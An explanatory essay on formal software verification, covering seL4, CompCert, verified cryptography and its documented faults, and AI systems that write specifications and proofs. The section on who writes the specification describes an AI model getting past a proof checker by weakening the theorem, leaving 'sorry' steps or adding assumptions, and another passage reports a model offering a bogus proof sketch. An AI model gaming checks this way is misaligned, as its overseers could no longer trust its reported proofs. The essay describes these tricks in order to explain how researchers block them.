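Writing a formal proof takes a lot of work. In a talk about learning Lean, a programmer who goes by CC describes spending two to three "painful weeks" on a one-page proof that no voting system can meet certain standards of fairness (CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*). The phrase "can be easily extended" in the paper became 30 lines of code with 16 branches. CC was a beginner, and an expert would have been faster, but having to spell out every obvious step is a common complaint.

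A proof assistant can also mislead an inattentive user. Lean lets people mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and continue. A theorem that depends on somebody else's unfinished theorem still gets the blue check marks that signal success, and only the list of assumptions shows that the proof is incomplete.

The two kinds of tool overlap. Lean has commands that work much like solvers, and one of them, omega, proves ordinary arithmetic statements automatically. But omega has to produce a proof that the kernel can check, so a bug in omega would normally make the proof fail rather than let Lean accept a false theorem.

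### Proving that two programs are equal

A specification can itself be a program. Buterin's example is the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The readable program copies the definition: fib(0) = 0, fib(1) = 1, and otherwise fib(n) = fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2). It is easy to trust and terribly slow, because it keeps recomputing the same numbers. Finding fib(50) this way takes about 40 billion calls of the function. A fast program keeps only the latest two numbers:

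```
a, c := 0, 1
repeat n times:
    a, c := c, a + c
return a
```

To prove that the two programs always agree, we use the invariant that after i rounds, a = fib(i) and c = fib(i + 1). It holds at the start, since fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. If it holds after i rounds, the next round sets a to fib(i + 1) and c to fib(i) + fib(i + 1), which is fib(i + 2), so the invariant also holds after i + 1 rounds. After n rounds the fast program therefore returns fib(n). This argument, called induction, lets a short proof cover infinitely many inputs.

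Buterin wants to apply the method to the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the software that runs Ethereum's smart contracts. A project called evm-asm writes this software directly in a processor's basic instructions. Adding two numbers takes 30 instructions, because the processor has to add them in four pieces and carry between the pieces. The readable version just adds them. Programmers usually have to compromise between speed and clarity, but a proof that the two versions are equivalent would let people study the readable one and run the fast one.

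Any mistake in the readable version will also be in the other. Buterin admits that there could be ten provably equivalent implementations with the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's implementations. Ethereum currently has several independently written implementations, which protects it when one of them is wrong. CC raises the related worry that Ethereum may move to a design in which only one matters.

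### Testing, fuzzing and proof

A tester who sends various amounts from Ann to Ben will never find the transfer bug. A fuzzer might miss it too, because two addresses picked at random from Ethereum's 2¹⁶⁰ possibilities will practically never be the same. If the fuzzer picks from ten accounts instead, about one transfer in ten will be a self-transfer, but the program won't crash, because 130 is an ordinary balance. To catch the bug, the fuzzer has to add up the balances after every transfer and compare the sums. Programmers call this property-based testing, and Milo recommends it for bugs like the one at bZx. So writing down "the sum never changes" is useful even if nobody proves it.

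Tests cover fewer inputs than a proof, but they run the real program on a real machine, including the parts the proof assumes are correct. CC describes lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original. A fuzzer ran the library 105 million times and found no memory vulnerabilities in it, but did find a bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a denial-of-service bug in an unverified part of the library.

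Buterin regards tests, type systems and proofs as versions of one method, in which the programmer states an intention in several different ways and a machine checks that they agree. Buterin suggests asking ten friends which properties a program ought to have and then trying to prove them all. For the transfer function, one friend would be enough if that friend asked what happens when a stranger orders the transfer.

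## Verified software in use and the bugs found in it

Engineers have put formally verified software into browsers, phones, cars and a military helicopter, and outsiders have had years to look for mistakes in some of it. The software's record shows which kinds of bugs a proof prevents and which can remain.

### A kernel and a helicopter

The kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices, so whoever controls it controls the machine. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, reported a proof that the C code of a complete kernel does only what its specification allows. The specification, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, describes how the kernel should respond to every request a program can make. The proof therefore implies that no request can crash the kernel or make it write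 past the end of a list.

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is a readable form of a processor's own instructions. The proof came to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse, and the team thought a second kernel like it would need about six. Before the proof, testing and a student project had turned up 16 bugs in the C code. The proof turned up another 144.

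The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein addressed the compiler assumption in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013) by showing that the compiled kernel matches its C code. The other assumptions mostly remained. NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, has since built part of its vehicles' operating system on seL4.

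DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the kernel against attackers in a program called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Boeing rebuilt software for Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot, so that seL4 kept the onboard programs in separate compartments. One compartment ran the camera on ordinary, unverified Linux. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks and full control of the camera's compartment. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the attackers couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight.

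At the start of the project, such a team could have taken over the helicopter easily, so the change is impressive. But the test involved only one team working for six weeks, and a foreign military could spend years. HACMS also paid several groups to develop new programming languages and code generators, so comparing its cost with seL4's would not be very useful.

### Random programs against a compiler

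A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce a vulnerability into a program whose source code is correct. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes Xavier Leroy's proof that programs compiled by CompCert, his C compiler, behave as their source code specifies. The project took three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler itself and three quarters are proof. The German company AbsInt sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU has used it for software that controls emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants.

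Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the correct result in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, many of them in GCC and LLVM, which compile most of the world's C programs.

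Csmith also found errors in CompCert, in places that the proof didn't cover or described too loosely. Buterin quotes one of them. PowerPC processors have an instruction that reserves memory for a function and stores the amount in 16 bits, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert produced −44,432. Leroy's mathematical description of the processor set no limit because it relied on the assembler, which runs after the compiler, to catch oversized numbers. If an assembler had kept only the lowest 16 bits, the compiled program would have moved its pointer to the reserved memory 21,104 bytes in the wrong direction.

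After Leroy's repairs, the team ran Csmith on CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no further mistranslation. This was true of no other compiler they tested. Testing with random programs can't show that no bugs are left, and Csmith's programs use only part of the C language. Still, every other compiler had bugs in its optimizer, and Leroy had proved CompCert's optimizer correct.

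*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) also describes a bug in an unverified part of CompCert. In a version for another processor, the last step, which prints the instructions as text, printed "and" instead of its opposite, "nand". The proof stopped just before this step. CompCert used the instruction only for one rare pattern, so only randomly generated programs exposed the mistake.

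### Proofs in browsers, phones and data centers

Cryptographic libraries are unusually well suited to formal proof. Each algorithm has a published standard that can serve as the specification, and most of the code runs for a fixed number of steps, which, according to *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024), lets tools do much of the proving automatically. But proving only the mathematics would miss many vulnerabilities. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of eight widely used libraries, classed 37.2 percent of their vulnerabilities as memory-safety problems, in which a program uses memory it shouldn't, and 27.2 percent as cryptographic.

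HACL*, a library by researchers at the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, comes with proofs that it is memory-safe and produces correct results. The researchers wrote it in F*, a language with built-in proofs, and a tool translates it into C. According to Karthikeyan Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), it has 245,000 lines of F*, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The ratio is less than two to one, compared with 23 to one for seL4. Solvers fill in many of the steps in F*, and one F* source can yield several versions for different processors. Bhargavan gives no total in person-years, but says researchers and doctoral students wrote the code over many years. Firefox and Linux both include parts of HACL*.

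In the nine years HACL* has been in use, its developers have twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in 1,800 lines of supporting C code that have no proof, for example in the part that handles the order in which different processors store bytes. Those lines make up a little over 1 percent of the generated code but accounted for most of the reported bugs. Bhargavan helped write HACL* and has a reason to present it well, but he is also reporting its faults.

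Engineers from Amazon and Galois, a verification firm, verified parts of two Amazon production libraries, s2n and AWS-LibCrypto, without changing their C and assembly code. Their tool runs the code on symbols instead of numbers. For example, if a function doubles its input x by shifting the bits one place to the left, the tool produces a formula for that shift, and a solver checks that the formula equals 2x for every x the machine can hold.

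Amazon has also applied proof outside cryptography. Chakarov, Geldenhuys, Heck and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe replacing the program that decides whether a customer's request may go ahead, which runs a billion times per second. Over four years, they wrote the new version in Dafny, proved it correct and translated it into Java. Specifying the program's behavior was difficult because customers relied on whatever the old version did, including undocumented behavior. So the team compared the two versions on a quadrillion real requests before switching. Amazon introduced the new version in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one.

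In May 2026, Apple published proofs for part of corecrypto, the cryptographic library in its phones, computers and watches. They cover ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signing data, two new standards that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Apple set out to prove that its code follows the standards. AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks* reports that the proofs have more than 50,000 steps and that Apple still assumes the compiler is correct. Reinhardt's *Apple shipped formal proofs for its post-quantum crypto* reports that about 2.5 billion Apple devices are in use.

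According to PT Security's *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations*, the work exposed a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code that ordinary testing had missed. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a similar discovery in a Rust version of SHA-3, a standard algorithm that scrambles data into an unpredictable string of bytes. ML-KEM and ML-DSA request this string in installments. If a request began partway through an eight-byte block, the function wrote the rest of that block and then started again at the beginning of the output, overwriting the bytes it had just written. A test that requests all the bytes at once never triggers this bug. It was found because the proof could not be completed for requests that start mid-block.

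*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to prove the code that nearly every Rust program uses, and it lists no new memory-safety vulnerability. The effort did find some wrong documentation and a few instructions that shifted bits incorrectly. This reflects well on Rust's testing and suggests that proof adds less where people have already tested hard.

Most of these proofs took specialists years, though the price may be falling fast. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a proof that AI completed in 11.4 hours for $467 after people supplied the specification. The proof covered only the library's portable code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

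### The libcrux faults

The best-documented failures come from libcrux, a Rust library by Bhargavan's company, Cryspen. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the same secret input produced different keys and signatures on an Apple computer and on a server with another ARM processor. Only some ARM processors have special instructions for SHA-3. On those without them, libcrux used substitute code that passed the wrong numbers to a shift operation, so every SHA-3 result was wrong. Bhargavan took the blame. His newer test machines had the instructions, so they never ran the substitute code.

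In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi (2026) then described thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs and four were in the specifications or proofs. One of the nine had caused messages in the Signal app to fail to decrypt. Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and has released a rival to hpke-rs, so he benefits when flaws in Cryspen's software are made public. But his findings are specific enough for others to check, and Cryspen has fixed several. An advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database credits him with two of the findings.

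Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes:

- a processor's instructions don't behave as the proof's model of them predicts;
- code that calls the proved functions leaves out a required check or mishandles errors;
- a specification omits something that real users need;
- the code that joins proved pieces together contains a mistake;
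- the specification or the proof is itself wrong.

His list doesn't cover physical leakage, and he deals with faulty translation tools in a second paper. He found the same types in Amazon's verified cryptography. But Amazon states that its proofs cover only part of its libraries, rechecks them whenever the code changes and records what it has proved for each processor. In *Guarantees in Software Security*, Marcel Böhme (2024) concludes more generally that attackers routinely break systems whose makers had given credible assurances.

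Buterin uses two of Kobeissi's cases and accepts the criticism. He argues that nobody can write down an intention completely, so a proof, like a test or a type, can only compare one written statement of the intention with another, and the code is itself such a statement. The more statements people write, and the more differently they have to think about the problem each time, the less likely it is that the statements all contain the same mistake. How well this works depends on the kind of failure.

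### Where another statement helps

**Unverified parts.** The SHA-3 substitute had no proof to compare it with, so Buterin's method would work here only if someone applied it to the whole library. The same is true of another fault Symbolic Software found, in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. In one version of the standard, a valid signature contains only numbers below 130,994, and the format can't hold a number above 131,072. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) showed that libcrux rejected only numbers of 262,066 or more. The check therefore never rejected anything, and libcrux could accept a malicious signature that other programs would refuse. Cryspen fixed this on 4 March 2026. One more statement of the limit, such as a test that submits a signature slightly over it, would have caught the fault.

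Verified software can lack a property that its specification leaves out. An ECDSA signature, a common kind of digital signature, consists of two numbers, r and s. If (r, s) is a valid signature for a message, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed number that belongs to the scheme. With n = 101, for example, anyone who sees a signature with s = 30 can make another with s = 71 without the secret key. A payment system that recognizes duplicates by their signatures would treat the second one as a new payment, so Bitcoin's rules require the smaller s. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reported that libcrux did not require the smaller s. The code can still satisfy a specification based on the general ECDSA standard, because that standard accepts both signatures.

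Buterin's ten friends could help here. If each has a 30 percent chance of remembering that signatures should be unique, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, provided they think independently. But ten people who all work from the ECDSA standard will probably all leave out the same rule, while one who has worked on Bitcoin will think of it at once. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Ji developed a tool that uses fuzzing to look for gaps in specifications. The tool could find some of the properties people forget.

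**Wrong specifications.** Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM contained a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers to save space and later restores them approximately. To restore a number x stored in d bits, a program divides 3,329 × x by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can round by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, the right number for the neighboring formula, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4, the specification turned 0 into 104 and 1 into 312, while the standard gives 0 and 208.

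The specification contained a wrong number, but the running code was correct, as Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) acknowledged. A proof that the code meets the specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build scripts made the checker accept that module without checking it, and the wrong number stayed from August 2024 until Kobeissi read the file in February 2026. Another unchecked proof was for the false claim that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. A specification of multiplication wrongly multiplied the first number by itself, so 3 times 5 came to 9.

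Buterin's reply applies best to this failure. Cryspen would have noticed that two of its statements disagreed if anyone had compared them. A third statement, such as "restoring 0 gives 0", would have failed immediately. Copying weakens the method, though. If the author had also copied 1,664 into the code, the proof would have gone through, and only someone who started from the published standard would have found the error.

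Cryspen and Kobeissi disagree about how much checking took place. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen accepts a change only if all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software found a setting that skips slow modules by default, and found nothing in the project that turned it off. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides with Kobeissi, puts the share of libcrux's deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4 percent. Anyone who can read a build script can settle this kind of dispute, but few library users read one.

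**Faulty tools.** Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust into F* so that F* can check proofs about it. If the translation is wrong, the proofs are about a different program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives an example involving addition. When a program adds 1 to a 32-bit number already at its maximum, 4,294,967,295, Rust stops the program in a test build, but in the build that users normally get, the number silently becomes 0. Hax translates addition as the version that stops, so a proof can establish that a function either gives the right answer or halts, even though the released function can continue with a wrong answer.

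This can happen only when another part of the program passes the function numbers that its precondition excludes, though Symbolic Software says such callers exist. The company wrote the example programs to demonstrate the gaps, so the errors in them aren't bugs in shipped products. It also found that hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and for loops of fixed length.

Proving more theorems in F* would not catch the plus-sign error, because they would all pass through the same translation. An additional check has to bypass that translation. Csmith did the equivalent for CompCert by generating random programs and running the compiled code. Lean's developers apply the same principle to the proof assistant when they recommend checking a proof with several independent checkers. Ordinary tests may not be enough, since Symbolic Software designed its examples to pass them.

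**Physical leakage.** A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles. Someone a few meters away can record these variations over hundreds of thousands of encryptions and work out the secret key, even if the code contains no mistake. This attack is called differential power analysis. Power use is one of several side channels, which are physical behaviors of a device that reveal secrets.

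Designers can defend against attacks that measure a chip's power use by splitting each secret bit s into two random-looking bits, a and b, that are equal when s is 0 and different when s is 1. Anyone who sees only a or only b learns nothing about s, so designers can prove the chip secure against an attacker who observes one place in the circuit at a time. But if the chip stores a and then overwrites it with b, this takes more power when the bit flips, which happens exactly when s is 1. An attacker who observes that one place can then learn s. The proof was valid, but only for a weaker attacker who could see a or b and not the change from one to the other.

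More statements of intent would not help, because they would describe only numbers, not electric current. Somebody has to measure real chips and improve the model. This hardly matters for a clinic's server in a locked room, but it matters a lot for a bank card or a stolen phone. Timing is a side channel that attackers can sometimes use over a network. Programmers write cryptographic code to take the same time whatever the secret is, but a compiler may add shortcuts that depend on the secret. Bhargavan says Cryspen has not proved that the compiled program is free of such shortcuts.

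### What the record means for ordinary software

The proofs removed hard bugs from the code they covered. In seL4 they exposed 144 bugs that testing had missed, and Csmith found none in CompCert's optimizer after six processor-years. Most of the bugs found later were in the surrounding unverified code, which is often much smaller. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an online essay, argues that a proof leaves attackers only side channels and differences between the specification and the world. The libcrux faults show that this is too optimistic unless the proof covers the whole program and somebody runs the proof. But those faults were easy to find, because Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The AI scans described earlier should therefore be able to find similar bugs cheaply.

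Cost is a bigger obstacle for ordinary software. Suppose the dental booking program has 100,000 lines. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, not counting the reusable tools, a proof would take about 126 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, it would cost $25 million, or more than $12,000 for each of the 2,000 clinics. Apple could spread the same cost over 2.5 billion devices, at one cent each. Governments, universities and some of the world's richest companies paid for most of the proofs in this section, and they chose small programs that many people depend on. *Kani*, a paper from Amazon about a more automatic tool for Rust, notes that full proofs take so much skilled work that few non-specialist teams adopt the tools for writing them.

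Even if AI makes it easy to prove software correct, ordinary software will still lack the clear and stable requirements that made these projects possible. The ML-KEM standard rarely changes, so Apple can prove its code once and benefit for years. A booking program may change every week, and each change can break a proof. The program also has no published standard, and Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* points out that without a specification there is nothing to verify. Amazon's authorization program comes closest to ordinary business software, and its team needed four years and a quadrillion examples to be confident that it had specified the right behavior.

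Galois also points out that a specification can be short and general. The Rust compiler already checks that programs written in the safe part of the language make no memory errors, which would prevent the one caused by an overlong name in the booking form. The company behind the form could add its rule about patients' records and leave the rest unproved. Clinics also benefit from other people's proofs without paying for them, because part of the cryptography in their browsers is already verified. This protects the connection between the patient and the clinic, but it doesn't fix a missing line in the form's code.

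## AI that writes specifications and proofs

The estimate of 126 person-years for the dental booking program assumes that specialists write the proof by hand. Language models can now write many proofs about programs, which could greatly reduce the labor of verification. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into mainstream software engineering. Whether he is right depends on how well models write proofs and whether people can specify what the models should prove.

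### Propose, check, try again

An AI usually proves a program correct through repeated attempts. Someone gives the model a specification, for example that a transfer never changes the sum of all balances. The model writes a function and a proof, and a proof assistant checks them. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns an error message or the statement still unproved. The model revises its work and resubmits it until the proof assistant accepts it or the budget runs out.

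The model would get stuck trying to prove the first version of the transfer function correct, because of the case where Ann transfers to herself. It could then fix the function and succeed with its next proof.

A model can safely retry a proof many times if a sound checker tests each attempt, because the checker never accepts a false theorem. Wrong attempts only waste time, and if one attempt in ten is correct, the model needs ten attempts on average. Retrying is dangerous with an unreliable reviewer, such as an AI that accepts 5 percent of wrong proofs. Of 1,000 attempts, it would accept the 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 31 percent of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the theorem is false, every attempt is wrong, and the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one of 50 attempts is 92 percent.

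In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers who work on the Monad blockchain report that AI agents have spent days trying to prove properties that were false. The same agents often found a counterexample immediately when asked for one. The engineers now write the specification, ask for counterexamples, fix the design and ask again before requesting a proof.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that tries to prove either a statement or its negation. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. An agent that gets stuck can hand parts of the problem to other agents, which start with an empty memory and return only their findings. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

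### What models can prove

EasyProver solved nearly everything in three of the four standard sets of verification problems on which Ganguly and colleagues tested it:

| Benchmark | Tasks | General-purpose models in papers from early 2026 | EasyProver, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | up to 19.6% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | up to 18.2% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | up to 23.6% | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that worked in its version of Lean |
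| NTP4VC | 600 | up to 1.7% | 99.5% |

The last two columns aren't strictly comparable. The earlier scores count only proofs, while EasyProver also gets credit for disproving a false statement, as it did nine times on NTP4VC. The earlier models also worked without a large team of agents. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the system around it.

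Findings in this area have gone out of date quickly. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models the same problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny, whose solver automates much of the proof, was the easiest, and Lean was still a serious barrier in February. By October EasyProver had solved all 77 of the Lean problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a larger collection of more than 12,000 problems. When that collection came out, models passed only 27 percent of its Lean tasks.

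Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test. An AI wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. Another agent wrote statements about the translated programs. With 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements, EasyProver proved 1,054, or 52.7 percent. It proved 84.1 percent of statements about unusual inputs but only 31.0 percent of statements of a program's full contract. The failed attempts took up to 470 hours of running time. Some of the unproved statements may be false. The team excluded statements it had asked the agent to make false and any for which a quick automatic test found a counterexample, but the agent could have written other false statements by mistake, and the test could have missed them.

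These programs are harder because, like ordinary software, they use loops, lists that change, and numbers of limited size. One of them sorts the numbers in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order. The program has 67 lines and its proof file has 336, but the proof establishes only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the same length. The same theorem would hold for a program that returned the list unsorted. EasyProver couldn't even prove that another sorting program, of 66 lines, always finishes without an error.

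In the six finished examples that Ganguly and colleagues print, the proof files have 5 to 22 lines for each line of Rust, compared with 23 for seL4. Relative to code length, the longest new proofs are about as long as seL4's, but nobody has to write them by hand. The paper's text gives no dollar cost per proof, so the $467 proof of cryptographic code described earlier is a better guide to the price, though it is only one case and people supplied its specification.

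### Projects and what remains unproved

Yoichi Hirai's evm-asm, which implements the Ethereum Virtual Machine in assembly, is the most ambitious of the projects Buterin mentions. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Hirai describes how AI agents write the assembly and the Lean proofs while he approves changes on his phone. He chose assembly because it is easier to reason about than C. A proof about assembly deals only with registers and memory, whereas a proof about C also has to rule out many operations that the language leaves undefined. His specification for addition requires the program to replace the second of two numbers with their sum and leave the machine ready for the next instruction. Lean checks the 20 lines of proof that follow, so people don't need to read them.

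By May 2026, according to CC, the project had about 1.8 million lines of Lean and proofs for more than 52 of the virtual machine's instructions. Separate proofs for the instructions don't show that a program combining them is safe. The project's description, *evm.asm*, warned in April against using the project for anything of value, partly because the developers hadn't checked their model of the processor against the official one. By June the developers were reconsidering the whole approach because Pancake, a language with a verified compiler, looked promising. The current code may never be part of the final product.

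The forum post *Proposal* describes another approach, writing the virtual machine in Lean or Rocq and compiling it with CompCert. Hirai objects to its speed. Programs compiled with CompCert run 10 to 20 percent slower than those compiled with an ordinary optimizing compiler, and Ethereum's developers want to produce a cryptographic proof of a whole block of transactions within a few seconds.

ArkLib is also unfinished. Verified zkEVM, the group that hosts it alongside evm-asm, describes it as a collection of verified "arguments of knowledge", a family of cryptographic proofs that includes STARKs. Buterin presents it as an attempt to build a completely verified STARK. Proving the one-sentence security property that makes STARKs good candidates for formal proof is therefore still a goal of the project.

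Buterin also points to unfinished Lean proofs about consensus protocols, the rules by which many computers agree on one order of transactions even if some of them send false information. A protocol should have safety, meaning that honest computers never confirm conflicting histories, and liveness, meaning that they keep confirming new transactions. He thinks stating everything people expect of a protocol is hard, but worth trying because bugs are so common. Category Labs has used Rocq to prove both properties for a model of Streamlet, a fairly simple protocol. It has not yet done so for Monad's own protocol, which uses complicated shortcuts to run faster.

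Category Labs has gone further with the part of the Monad blockchain that executes transactions. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, so they use a balance that is three blocks old to judge whether a user can pay the fee. If the user had spent the money since, execution would fail and the blockchain would halt, so Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. The engineers proved that any transaction the computers accept can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and they guess that it would now take less than one.

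The proof exposed a bug in the design before anyone wrote the code. The check protected only the sender's reserve, but Bob could send a transaction that emptied Alice's account through a contract she had authorized. In June 2026 the engineers gave the old design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this bug and found a different one.

Another bug appeared later in the C++ code. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, and the check didn't record that its result depended on such a balance being right. One computer on the test network crashed. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find this bug when given the code and the design document. When the engineers gave it the function's formal specification, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, but found the bug when they asked for a counterexample. A good specification can therefore help even without a proof. The engineers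 chose these examples themselves and admit that they ran too few trials for firm conclusions. In one other case, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 found a design bug without formal methods.

Category Labs has since proved that the C++ version of the reserve check matches its model. The corresponding check in the consensus software, which is written in Rust, has no proof. The proof about fees assumes seven properties of the Ethereum Virtual Machine. The engineers also proved that executing a block in parallel gives the same result as executing it in order, but that proof covers a simplified version of the code from February 2025, and the real code has changed since. They aim to verify the entire execution program.

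Runtime Verification, a company that checks critical software, used AI to help test Supernode, the program that decides which messages are valid between chains in Optimism, a network of blockchains built on Ethereum. Some mistakes in Supernode would make a chain build on invalid records, and others would stall all the chains. During a ten-week extension of an audit, the company's engineers wrote a Dafny model of the core logic by hand. They then used AI to help fuzz the actual Go program and compare it with the model. Because fuzzing tries only some inputs, the program could still differ from the model on others.

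### Who writes the specification, and who reads it

A model can also get past the checker by changing the theorem. If it can't prove that the faulty transfer function preserves the sum, it could add the precondition that the sender and the recipient are different accounts. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the function would still create money whenever Ann pays herself. The model could also leave a step marked "sorry" or add the missing fact as an assumption.

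Ganguly and colleagues block these tricks by freezing the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so that the model can change only the proof. A separate program then rejects the file if it contains "sorry" or any assumption that isn't on a fixed list. In their LeetCode test, one agent writes the statement before another tries to prove it. Freezing stops the model from weakening a statement, but it doesn't help if the statement was weak from the beginning, as the theorem about the length of the sorted list was.

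*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the specification matters. The researchers took 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and had an AI system write a formal specification for each correct fix. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues with different kinds of help. An issue counted as resolved if the model's repair passed hidden tests. The ranges cover three verification tools.

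| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the project's code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and a list of the places to change | 88.2% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing its own specification didn't help the model, but being given a correct one removed about two thirds of its failures. Judging by the third row, part of that gain came from the specification showing which functions to change. The test is somewhat generous, because the AI that wrote the correct specifications had seen the accepted fix and the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new bug.

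Only 56 percent of the specifications the model wrote itself passed an audit. The most common fault, in 42.5 percent of cases, was that the specification covered too little of what the issue required. For example, it might describe one function perfectly but omit two others that also needed to change. Specifications from unsuccessful repairs failed the audit 92 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for successful ones. The auditors were language models, so these figures are less certain than a checked proof.

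The tests had problems too. Ma and colleagues asked an auditor to look for inputs on which a repair that had passed the tests behaved differently from the project's own fix. If repairs that behaved differently count as failures, the 85.0 percent in the first row falls to 58.2 percent. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a short bug report rarely specifies what should happen for every input.

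One of the issues concerned a chart whose edges were cut off. It isn't enough to specify that the frame must contain every point, because an enormous frame would do that. The specification also requires each side of the frame to touch a point. Ma and colleagues look for gaps like this in several ways:

- They check the old, buggy code against the specification, which must reject it.
- They alter the correct program one operator at a time, for example from < to ≤, and expect most of the altered versions to fail.
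- They ask AI agents to write a wrong program that satisfies the specification.
- They run the real functions on random inputs to test the assumptions that the proof makes about them.

The first of these would catch the weakened transfer theorem, because the faulty function satisfies it.

People still have to judge whether the final statement is what they want. In CC's division of labor, AI writes the code and the proofs, while people decide what to prove and notice when a specification looks wrong. CC cites an estimate that 95 to 99 percent of a proof needs no human review. For evm-asm's 1.8 million lines, that would leave 18,000 to 90,000 lines to read.

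A specification can also be accurate but have no connection to the program that people run. *Btc-verified*, by ProofOfKeags, describes a formal version of the Bitcoin protocol in Lean. AI wrote all of it, and ProofOfKeags, a software engineer new to formal verification, read every line. The first notable result concerns the Merkle root, a short number that summarizes all the transactions in a block. Bitcoin computes it by combining transactions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. If one is left over, Bitcoin pairs it with itself, so the lists A, B, C and A, B, C, C have the same root. Bitcoin Core, the program that most of the network runs, checks for such repetitions. The Lean proof shows that with a check of this kind, two different lists can share a root only if somebody has broken the underlying hash function.

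But ProofOfKeags calls the project "structurally incapable of giving guarantees about Bitcoin Core's behavior". The Lean version is a separate description that a person and an AI wrote after studying the protocol, so its proofs would remain valid even if Bitcoin Core's C++ code contained a mistake or someone changed it. Category Labs avoids this gap by using a tool that converts the C++ code into Rocq, though it then has to trust the tool and its mathematical account of C++. The Bitcoin proofs are still useful for settling arguments about what the protocol's rules imply.

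### The prediction after ten months

Kleppmann's argument is mainly economic. For most software, he wrote, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of that cost. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, more software will be worth proving. AI-written code also creates a need for proof, since people would rather not review it all. He expected proof writing to be fully automated within a few years and thought the last obstacle would be persuading programmers that proving software had become practical.

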